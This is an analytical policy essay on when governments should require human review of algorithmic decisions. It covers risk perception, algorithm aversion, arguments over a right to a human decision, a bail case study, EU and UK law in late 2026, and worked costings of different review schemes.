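Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public alarm makes governments spend heavily on small risks and neglect larger ones. In one of his cases, a company fought an order to spend another $9.3 million cleaning up a waste site. The extra work would have raised the number of days a year on which children could safely eat small amounts of the soil from 70 to 245, but no children played there because the site was a swamp. Breyer wanted a small group of experienced civil servants, insulated from politics, to move money to wherever it would save the most lives.

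Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, attributes such spending partly to "probability neglect," in which people hardly consider how likely an outcome is if it frightens them enough. In an experiment he cites (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001), people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock but only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. He concludes that cost-benefit analysis should guide policy. On this view, a department should hire reviewers only where they prevent more harm than the same money would prevent elsewhere.

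In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic describes a study in which members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths. Lay people could estimate those deaths fairly well when asked, but they also cared whether a hazard was dreaded, uncontrollable, unfamiliar or unfairly distributed.

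Slovic adds that even a death count involves a value judgment. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mining became much safer per ton of coal but slightly more dangerous per miner. An algorithm's error rate is ambiguous in the same way, because it can fall overall while rising for a small group.

Sunstein's answer draws on Slovic's later research. People who dislike a technology tend to rate it as both riskier and less useful, which suggests that a general feeling drives both ratings. An apparent concern about control may therefore be ordinary fear. But this doesn't discredit every concern on Slovic's list, since someone can calmly object to bearing a risk they never agreed to.

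Breyer's proposal has a different weakness, because insulated officials can be wrong too. Senior Australian officials went ahead with Robodebt despite legal advice against it. A defender of Breyer could reply that those officials never made an honest estimate of the harm, which cost-benefit analysis requires. That is fair, but it means the public needs a way to check the experts' figures.

Sunstein accepts that governments should respond to people's values, though not to their factual mistakes. Applying that rule requires telling the two apart.

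### Which kinds of aversion are mistakes

Sunstein and Gaffe attribute algorithm aversion mainly to five sources: a desire for agency, moral or emotional qualms, a belief that human experts have unique knowledge, ignorance of why algorithms perform well, and a tendency to forgive human errors more readily than algorithms' errors. They consider aversion reasonable when the algorithm lacks local knowledge or when people care about something besides accuracy. They think it does the most damage when it comes from bias or a lack of information.

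Agency is a weaker reason for human control in public decisions than in personal ones. Sunstein and Gaffe have in mind someone choosing between their own judgment and an algorithm's, such as a retiree who prefers to pick their own investments. For a benefit claimant, the alternatives are usually an algorithm and a caseworker, and having the caseworker decide doesn't by itself give the claimant any more agency.

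The belief in expertise can be partly true and still be a poor guide. About a tenth of the judges in the bail study mentioned earlier did better than the algorithm, but Sunstein and Gaffe ask whether anyone could identify those judges in time to rely on them. A defendant who insists on a judge will probably get one who does no better than the algorithm.

Moral qualms are the hardest to classify. Sunstein and Gaffe suspect that some are rules of thumb applied where they don't work, and they warn of a "tragedy" if aversion to algorithms is strongest in grave decisions, where extra errors do the most harm. They hope that strong evidence of better results would overcome the qualms. It might, but the belief that only people should punish people isn't a factual mistake, so evidence can show that it leads to worse results but not that it is false.

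Sunstein and Gaffe also suggest making algorithms easy to use or the default. Bambauer and Risch found that people tend to stay with whichever decision-maker they are given, so a default would lead people to accept a bad algorithm as readily as a good one. The department can therefore justify making an algorithm the default only after it has shown that the algorithm is better than the human decision-maker.

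### Whether the demand survives information

If people drop a demand once they have better information, the demand probably rested on a belief about the facts. A field experiment that began in February 2023 tested how much information changes Americans' views of AI in government. Researchers hired workers on Mechanical Turk for what looked like ordinary jobs, and 1,502 completed the final survey. The workers first said whether they would support using algorithms instead of people for decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and placing police patrols.

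A few days later, either an algorithm or a named member of staff gave each worker a job that paid $3 or $1. The researchers made this assignment at random, and the work was the same in both jobs. Workers rated the tone of eight comments by experts. For some, the comments were about AI, and either seven were favorable or seven were critical. The rest read comments about fashion. Four to seven days later, an apparently unrelated employer asked the workers again about AI in government.

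Having an algorithm as a boss made workers less satisfied and they put in less effort, but it didn't change their views on policy. The favorable comments, however, raised their support by 12 percentage points for using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and the critical ones lowered it by 8. Favorable comments persuaded even people who had been skeptical. Views on using AI in decisions about parole and restraining orders barely changed.

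The effects lasted for days, and nobody knows whether they lasted for months. Because the comments were one-sided, the experiment shows that people can be persuaded, but not what they would conclude from balanced evidence. The comments also gave no error rates for an algorithm and a human doing the same job. The researchers found no difference between Democrats and Republicans in early 2023, but people may be less open-minded now that the parties have moved apart on AI.

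There is less evidence on what people think after long discussion. After five days, the two British citizens' juries described earlier still put considerable weight on explanations when AI screens job applicants or selects offenders for a rehabilitation program. Discussion evidently didn't persuade them that only accuracy matters. However, the juries had no comparison group, and they considered whether AI decisions should be explained rather than whether a human should make them.

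An official can therefore expect information to reduce the demand for human control in some administrative decisions, but shouldn't count on the same effect in decisions about punishment. People who still want human control after being informed may be mistaken, or they may be asking for something they are owed regardless of how accurate the decisions are.

### A right to a human decision

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that people are sometimes owed a human decision even if an AI would reach the same result. Judges and doctors have duties to the particular people in front of them. Respecting those people requires someone to understand what the decision will mean for their lives and take responsibility for it. An AI can't do this, so leaving a grave decision to an AI wrongs the person even when the decision is correct. The judges and doctors also lose something, because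 they stop practicing moral judgment.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) give a different reason, arguing that automated decisions tend to rely on what can be measured and that this changes the nature of the decision. An algorithm's prediction of whether a prisoner will reoffend may be accurate but leave out whether the prisoner has been punished enough.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examines the main arguments for such a right and finds that none justifies it in general. He doubts that human decision-makers necessarily show more respect than machines do. A defendant may feel more humiliated by a hurried official's two-minute assessment than by a machine's impersonal one.

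Huq also discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. A human appeal can correct a mistake like this, but people whom the machine rightly refused can appeal too, and the reviewer may wrongly approve some of them. Suppose 1,000 people appeal, of whom 100 were wrongly refused, and the reviewer approves 60% of those 100 and 10% of the other 900. The appeals would correct 60 errors and create 90 new ones. If the program's budget is fixed, some of those 90 people will take money from people who need it more.

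Appeals may also favor the well-off. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, a shorter version of Huq's argument, discusses the students who received predicted grades when the pandemic cancelled their exams in 2020. If the predictions favored wealthy schools, wealthy families would keep the inflated grades and be better able to challenge the low ones. Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, which regulators would enforce through audits. He would not use machines for moral judgments or for tasks with nothing suitable to predict.

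The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) supports Huq and suggests that people may eventually demand a right to a machine's decision when the machine is better. It points out that eBay customers who use the site's automated dispute tool are more likely to return than customers who never have a dispute. A fair process may not always need a human, though much less is at stake in a disputed purchase than in a prison sentence.

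Huq's case against appeals is weaker where the machine is very inaccurate. Michigan's fraud findings were wrong about half as often when staff worked with MiDAS as when it decided alone, though the staff may have had easier cases. Huq says the staff's record was still not much better than flipping a coin, but if 5% of claimants had committed fraud, 95% of accusations made by coin flip would have been wrong.

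Audits also can't completely replace appeals, because a person wrongly refused this month can't wait for next year's audit. Nor do audits address Susienka's argument, which doesn't depend on accuracy. Susienka cites Huq as an advocate of the right, though Huq argues against it. Still, Susienka and Huq are closer in practice than in theory. Susienka accepts that using an AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and would leave the choice of which cases deserve protection to public debate.

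*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes a middle position, judging a data-driven rule by how far it takes individual circumstances into account, how uncertain it is and how much harm it could do. A department could meet this standard without involving a human in every case, for example by sending uncertain, high-stakes cases to a caseworker who can gather more facts.

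Adding a human reviewer to an algorithm may not be enough. Susienka doubts that staff would often use a power to override the algorithm. Solove and Matsumi concede that people often review algorithms badly, and Green found the same in government programs.

### Sorting the demand

The arguments above apply to different reasons for wanting a human, so an official should find out which reasons people have before deciding how to respond. A survey could ask whether people would still want a person if tests showed that the person made as many mistakes as the algorithm. It could also ask whether they would be satisfied with someone who listened and explained but couldn't change the result, and whether the person would have to come from outside the department.

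The department should use its own cases to test the public's belief that humans make fewer errors than the automated system, and publish the result, including error rates for each group. If humans do make fewer errors, the public was right and the department should provide human control. It makes sense to run this test first, because the result shows how much of the demand remains to be explained.

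If people want **a voice or respect**, the department should provide it directly, with a hearing or an explanation, and state how many extra errors will result. If a caseworker is wrong in 5% of cases and the algorithm in 4%, every hundred people who choose the caseworker will get about one extra wrong decision. People who know this are entitled to choose the caseworker anyway if the errors harm only them, but if the errors harm others, those people's interests count too.

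**Distrust of the institution.** When people distrust a department, having one of its employees make the decision may not address their distrust. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, whose water had been contaminated with lead, dropped a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective pipes. Huq writes that the city did so under community pressure, and that people choosing where to dig found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Residents had good reason to distrust officials who had told them the water was safe, but the city still ran the digging, and the search was now worse. Having an outside body publish the tool's results and check a random sample of the homes it skipped would have addressed the distrust without giving up the tool.

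**Loyalty to a group.** People may want human control because their party or community does, as the theory of cultural cognition predicts. Their votes should count as much as anyone's when a legislature chooses the rule. But the number of people who think this way isn't evidence that humans make fewer errors, and the department shouldn't present it as such.

Many people will have more than one reason, and some won't know their reasons, so the sorting will be rough. But even a rough sorting can show that a department is about to choose the wrong remedy.

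### The procedure applied to bail

Suppose a city plans to let an algorithm decide who goes to jail before trial, and voters propose a law requiring a judge to make every such decision. Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient and strict judges in New York City records and estimated that an algorithm could jail up to 42% fewer people without increasing the number who missed court dates. Even if the true reduction were half that, or 21%, the algorithm would jail 790 people where judges would jail 1,000. The law would then put 210 more people in jail without improving court attendance.

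The positions lead to different recommendations, which would burden different people. Breyer and Slovic wrote about other risks, so the table extends their reasoning to bail.

| Position | What the city should do | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Breyer and Sunstein | Let the algorithm decide if local tests confirm that it is better | Defendants with unusual circumstances that it overlooks |
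| Slovic | Weigh fairness, control and consent alongside the number of people jailed | The 210 extra people in jail, if those concerns keep judges in charge |
| Sunstein and Gaffe | Publish the comparison and correct mistaken beliefs about judges | Defendants whose sound objections officials dismiss as bias |
| Susienka | Have a judge make each decision and take responsibility for it | The 210 extra people in jail |
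| Huq | Audit the algorithm instead of relying on individual appeals | People wrongly jailed before an audit finds the fault |

Under this procedure, the city would start with beliefs about errors, since many of Bansak and Paulson's respondents thought that judges outperform algorithms. The city should compare judges with the algorithm on its own cases and publish the results. The experiment with workers suggests that this may not change many minds about a decision as serious as jail, so the city should survey people again afterwards.

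If many people still want defendants to have a hearing, the city could hold hearings only for the 790 the algorithm would detain. It would release everyone else, and a judge would decide whether to release or jail each of the 790. A person would then take responsibility for every detention, which is much of what Susienka asks for, and judges couldn't add any wrongful detentions to those the algorithm would make.

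This hearing can also do harm, as Huq points out about one-sided appeals. Suppose the judges released 80 of the 790 and 24 of those missed their court dates. Some of those released might also commit crimes, and their victims would have had no say in the arrangement. The city should publish these figures every year so that voters can judge whether the hearings are worthwhile.

Defendants who distrust the court may not be reassured by one of its judges. The one-sided rule would prevent judges from overriding release recommendations more often for Black defendants, as Kentucky's judges did, but they could still be more lenient toward white defendants. An auditor from outside the court should therefore compare the judges' releases by race.

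Finally, some voters will support the law because their party does. The legislature may give weight to that preference, but most voters will never be among the 210. A majority's wish for a human judge is a weak reason to keep someone else in jail, especially when a hearing limited to release would meet much of that demand.

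## Choosing a rule and checking that it works

A department can have a person review every case, let people request a review, or require the algorithm to perform well and let it decide alone. For a department with 200,000 decisions a year and a 2% error rate, reviewing every case corrects more errors than review on request, but it also leads reviewers to overturn many more correct decisions. Review on request can therefore leave fewer errors overall if enough of the people with a wrong decision ask for one, and it costs a twentieth as much.

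### What each instrument gives the person affected

| Instrument | What the person gets | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory human decision | A person decides the case without anyone having to ask | The person may err more often than the algorithm |
| Review of every case | Someone checks the result before it takes effect | The check may be a formality, which the person affected can't see |
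| Review on request | A second decision, by a human | People who don't realize the result is wrong never ask |
| Opt-out at the start | A human evaluation instead of the algorithm's | People must choose before they know what the algorithm would have decided |
| Independent audit | A system that should treat their group better in future | Nobody reopens their own case |
| Performance standard | A smaller chance of a wrong decision | Anyone who still gets one has nobody to turn to |
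| Temporary human requirement | A human decision or review until evidence shows it is unnecessary | The rule may lapse, or carry on, without anyone looking at the evidence |

Wang and colleagues describe the opt-out as a form of exit and the appeal as a form of voice, terms they take from the economist Albert Hirschman. A job applicant can also exit by applying elsewhere, but a benefit claimant can't, so an opt-out may be their only exit.

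An opt-out also gives the department better evidence of demand than a poll does. If the application form states how long the automated decision and the caseworker's decision will each take, the share of people who choose the caseworker shows how many want a human even if they have to wait longer.

Audits and performance standards protect people who would never think to complain, but they don't let anyone challenge their own result. Wang and colleagues warn that applicants lose a way to do this when an employer adds an audit but removes human re-review. The job seekers in their experiment valued an appeal more than twice as much as an audit. A department can provide both protections by combining a performance standard with a right to review on request.

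### The law in December 2026

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organization may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can obtain human intervention and contest the decision. If a law authorizes the automation, as may happen with public benefits, that law must include suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't specify that these must include human intervention.

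Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal abandons the article's current structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes an April 2026 compromise text that kept the prohibition but relaxed the contract exception. A lender, for example, could rely on that exception even if a person could have made the decision.

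The Council, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on October 21 (Council of the European Union's *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament also agrees on a position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. On November 19, a coalition that includes the French human rights league was still urging lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights (LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). The original Article 22 therefore still applies.

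The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems and the people who oversee them. These systems include some used in hiring and policing. Article 14 requires providers to design them so that people can understand the output, stay alert to automation bias and override the result. Article 26(2) requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

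These duties don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, they start on August 2, 2028. The amendment, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason. Even when Article 14 applies, it won't entitle a rejected applicant to a human decision or set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

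Britain loosened its rules when the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK version of Article 22 with provisions that took effect on February 5, 2026, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Organizations may now let an algorithm make most significant decisions alone if they inform people, let them comment on and contest the decision, and offer human intervention. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

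Under the British law, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful" human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, proposed a demanding test in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Reviewers must consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits, have authority to change the result and act before the decision takes effect. Entering the data or making occasional spot checks isn't enough. By this test, Australia's aged-care decisions would be solely automated, although an assessor conducts the interview and a delegate formally decides.

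The strength of the British test depends on the government, because ministers can define "meaningful" by regulation, with Parliament's approval. The Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services, whose decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if a human merely has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them.

Article 22 and its British replacement protect people only from decisions made without a human. As a side effect, an organization that adds a reviewer no longer has to offer human intervention afterwards, unless another law provides an appeal, so a claimant could be worse off with a careless reviewer than with none.

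New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, sets no requirements for human decision-makers. Employers that use certain automated tools in hiring must commission an independent bias audit and notify candidates. Wang and colleagues point out that the notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but employers don't have to provide one. Enforcement has also been weak. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had found one violation among 32 companies, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 potential violations.

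California imposes a much stronger duty on health insurers. Under Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025, AI may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician must decide, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. A doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim, as the lawsuit against Cigna alleges, would be unlikely to meet that standard. But the law sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't require insurers to publish how often their clinicians disagree with the software, so a regulator would have to investigate to find violations.

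### What review costs

Suppose a review costs 40, and reviewers correct 40% of the wrong decisions they see but wrongly change 0.5% of the correct ones. At a 2% error rate, 200,000 decisions include 4,000 wrong ones and 196,000 correct ones. Reviewing them all costs 8 million. It corrects 1,600 errors and creates 980, which leaves 620 fewer errors at a cost of about 12,900 each.

Now suppose the department reviews only the cases of people who appeal. If 10,000 people appeal and 20% of their decisions are wrong, the reviews cost 400,000 and correct 800 errors, or 500 per correction. The reviewers also change 40 of the 8,000 correct decisions to wrong ones, so the net reduction is 760 errors, at about 526 each.

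The most important assumption is how many wronged people appeal. In the example, 2,000 of the 4,000 do. The last column shows the result if only 1,000 do, while the same 8,000 people with correct decisions still appeal.

| | Review of every case | Review on request | Review on request, half as many wronged people appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 200,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Cost | 8 million | 400,000 | 360,000 |
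| Errors corrected | 1,600 | 800 | 400 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 980 | 40 | 40 |
| Net corrections | 620 | 760 | 360 |
| Cost per net correction | 12,900 | 526 | 1,000 |

If half as many wronged people appeal, review on request still costs far less per correction, but it now produces fewer corrections than reviewing every case. The two produce the same number when about 41% of wronged people appeal. Below that rate, a department might consider paying for full review, although the extra corrections are expensive. In the last column's case, 260 more corrections would cost another 7.64 million, or about 29,400 each.

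Real appeal rates may be much lower. The Australian health department had received 989 requests for review of aged-care decisions by early June 2026, about seven months after the algorithm took over, in a system that makes over 200,000 assessments a year. If only 1,000 of the 200,000 people in the example appealed, and 20% of their decisions were wrong, each correction would still cost 500, but only 80 decisions would be corrected. The cost per correction can therefore be low even when almost nobody gets help.

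The calculation also assumes that reviewers treat an appeal like any other case. They might catch more errors on appeal, because the person appealing can supply missing facts. But they hear only one side, so they might be too generous. If they wrongly changed 10% of the 8,000 correct decisions, as in the earlier example about Huq's argument, they would create 800 errors and cancel the gain.

The benefit of reviewing every case depends even more on how often reviewers spoil correct decisions. If they spoil 0.82% of correct decisions instead of 0.5%, the department pays 8 million for no improvement.

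Finally, the example treats all errors as equally harmful and assumes that each one hurts the person concerned. People rarely appeal a mistake in their favor, so a department that worries about overpayments needs another check. The example also assumes that the appeal comes in time, though it probably wouldn't have for John Wilson.

### When review exists only on paper

A requirement for human review can become a formality even if the rule stays the same. If reviewers cost 60 an hour, a review cost of 40 per case pays for 40 minutes. Reviewing 200,000 cases a year then takes about 83 people working 1,600 hours each. A department that hires only ten can still have a person look at every case, but for less than five minutes each.

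Organizations' own descriptions of their oversight are unlikely to show whether it works. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 84% of organizations using AI said they checked its output, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. Those answers don't show how often a check changed anything.

A department's records are more useful because they show how often reviewers override the algorithm, and reviewers can't correct more errors than the number of cases they override. If the algorithm errs in 2% of cases and reviewers override 0.1%, they catch at most one error in twenty. But a healthy override rate needn't be high. The reviewers in the costing example, who catch 40% of errors, would override only 1.3% of cases.

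Time per case can also reveal a nominal review, but averages are unreliable because someone may leave a file open over lunch. It is better to count the reviews that took less time than anyone would need to read the file.

The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant errors for them to find. Airports do something similar, inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. A department could mix wrong results into the reviewers' normal work and remove them before any letter goes out. The planted errors should resemble the algorithm's real ones, since reviewers are much better at spotting typing mistakes than broken rules.

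The test also needs enough planted errors. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors on average has a 17% chance of catching two or fewer out of ten, so ten is too few to judge a reviewer by.

When people have to request a review, the system can fail even if the staff do excellent work, because some groups appeal less than others. Suppose an algorithm makes wrong decisions about 2,000 people in each of two groups, and 1,500 of them appeal in the first group but only 500 in the second. Reviewers who catch 40% of the errors they see in both groups will correct 600 in the first and 200 in the second. That leaves 1,400 uncorrected errors in the first group and 1,800 in the second, even though the algorithm and the reviewers treated the groups equally. To detect this gap, the department has to estimate how many people in each group received a wrong decision, not just count appeals.

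When a nominal review fails, the reviewer may get the blame, a problem the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators thought a valve had closed because of a light on their panel, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

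The fatal Uber crash in Arizona is a harder case. Prosecutors decided that the company wasn't criminally liable, and the safety operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She shared the blame because she wasn't watching the road, but Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

After a serious error, a department should ask whether the reviewer had the information, time and authority to prevent it. If it disciplines caseworkers for approving results they couldn't change, the requirement for human review protects managers and suppliers instead of claimants.

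### When to end or tighten the rule

A department can test whether reviewers help without leaving anyone unprotected. It records the algorithm's result before the reviewer sees it, then asks an independent panel to judge a random sample of the cases the reviewer changed. For yes-or-no decisions, the panel only needs to judge changed cases, because the reviewer had no effect on the rest.

In the costing example, reviewers change 2,580 decisions and improve 62% of them. If a panel judged 500 of these and found the same share, the margin of error would be about four points, small enough to show that the reviewers were doing more good than harm. The panel shouldn't know which result came from the algorithm. This method works for benefits and aged care, where experts can reassess a case, but not for bail.

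The department should also have the panel examine 2,000 random decisions that nobody appealed. The panel should find about 21 errors if half of all wronged people appeal, and about 38 if only one in twenty does. Either count could easily be off by about ten, so a department that wants a precise answer needs a larger sample. It also needs extra cases from small groups, such as people with rare diseases, because a random 2,000 might include only four of their cases.

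The numbers in this table fit the costing example, and another department would need its own. It should set them before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to choose numbers that justify what it already wanted to do.

| What the checks find | What the department should do |
|---|---|
| Reviewers' changes make decisions worse at least as often as better | End review of every case and keep review on request |
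| Reviewers prevent harm, but less than they cost | Review only the cases the algorithm flags as uncertain |
| Reviewers catch fewer than 20% of planted errors | Give them more time, information or authority, then test again |
| Wronged people in one group appeal half as often as in another | Help that group appeal, or review refusals without waiting for a request |
| Appeals take longer than people can safely wait | Set a deadline, after which the person gets provisional help |
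| The algorithm's error rate rises above 3% | Review every case until someone fixes the algorithm |

A rule that requires human review temporarily could make an outside body responsible for publishing, by a fixed date, evidence on whether the algorithm can work alone. The rule could also state in advance which results would end the requirement. A deadline alone, such as expiry after two years, is a poor way to end it because the algorithm's supplier gains by producing no evidence. If the requirement instead lasts until someone proves that the algorithm can work alone, reviewers whose jobs depend on the requirement have little reason to cooperate, and claimants may suffer errors that the reviewers add.

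How often to check depends on how quickly harm builds up. In automated recruitment, the ICO expects regular testing and monthly reviews for bias, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. If a system makes 200,000 decisions a year and is checked only once a year, a fault could affect tens of thousands of people before anyone notices.

Evidence that an algorithm works well without human review applies only to the version the department tested. If the algorithm or the law changes, the department should require human review again until it has new results. Some checking should continue permanently. If a fault made half of all decisions wrong, reviewers who checked 20 random cases a week and caught 40% of the errors in them would have about a 99% chance of catching at least one in the first week. At 40 per review, this would cost 41,600 a year.
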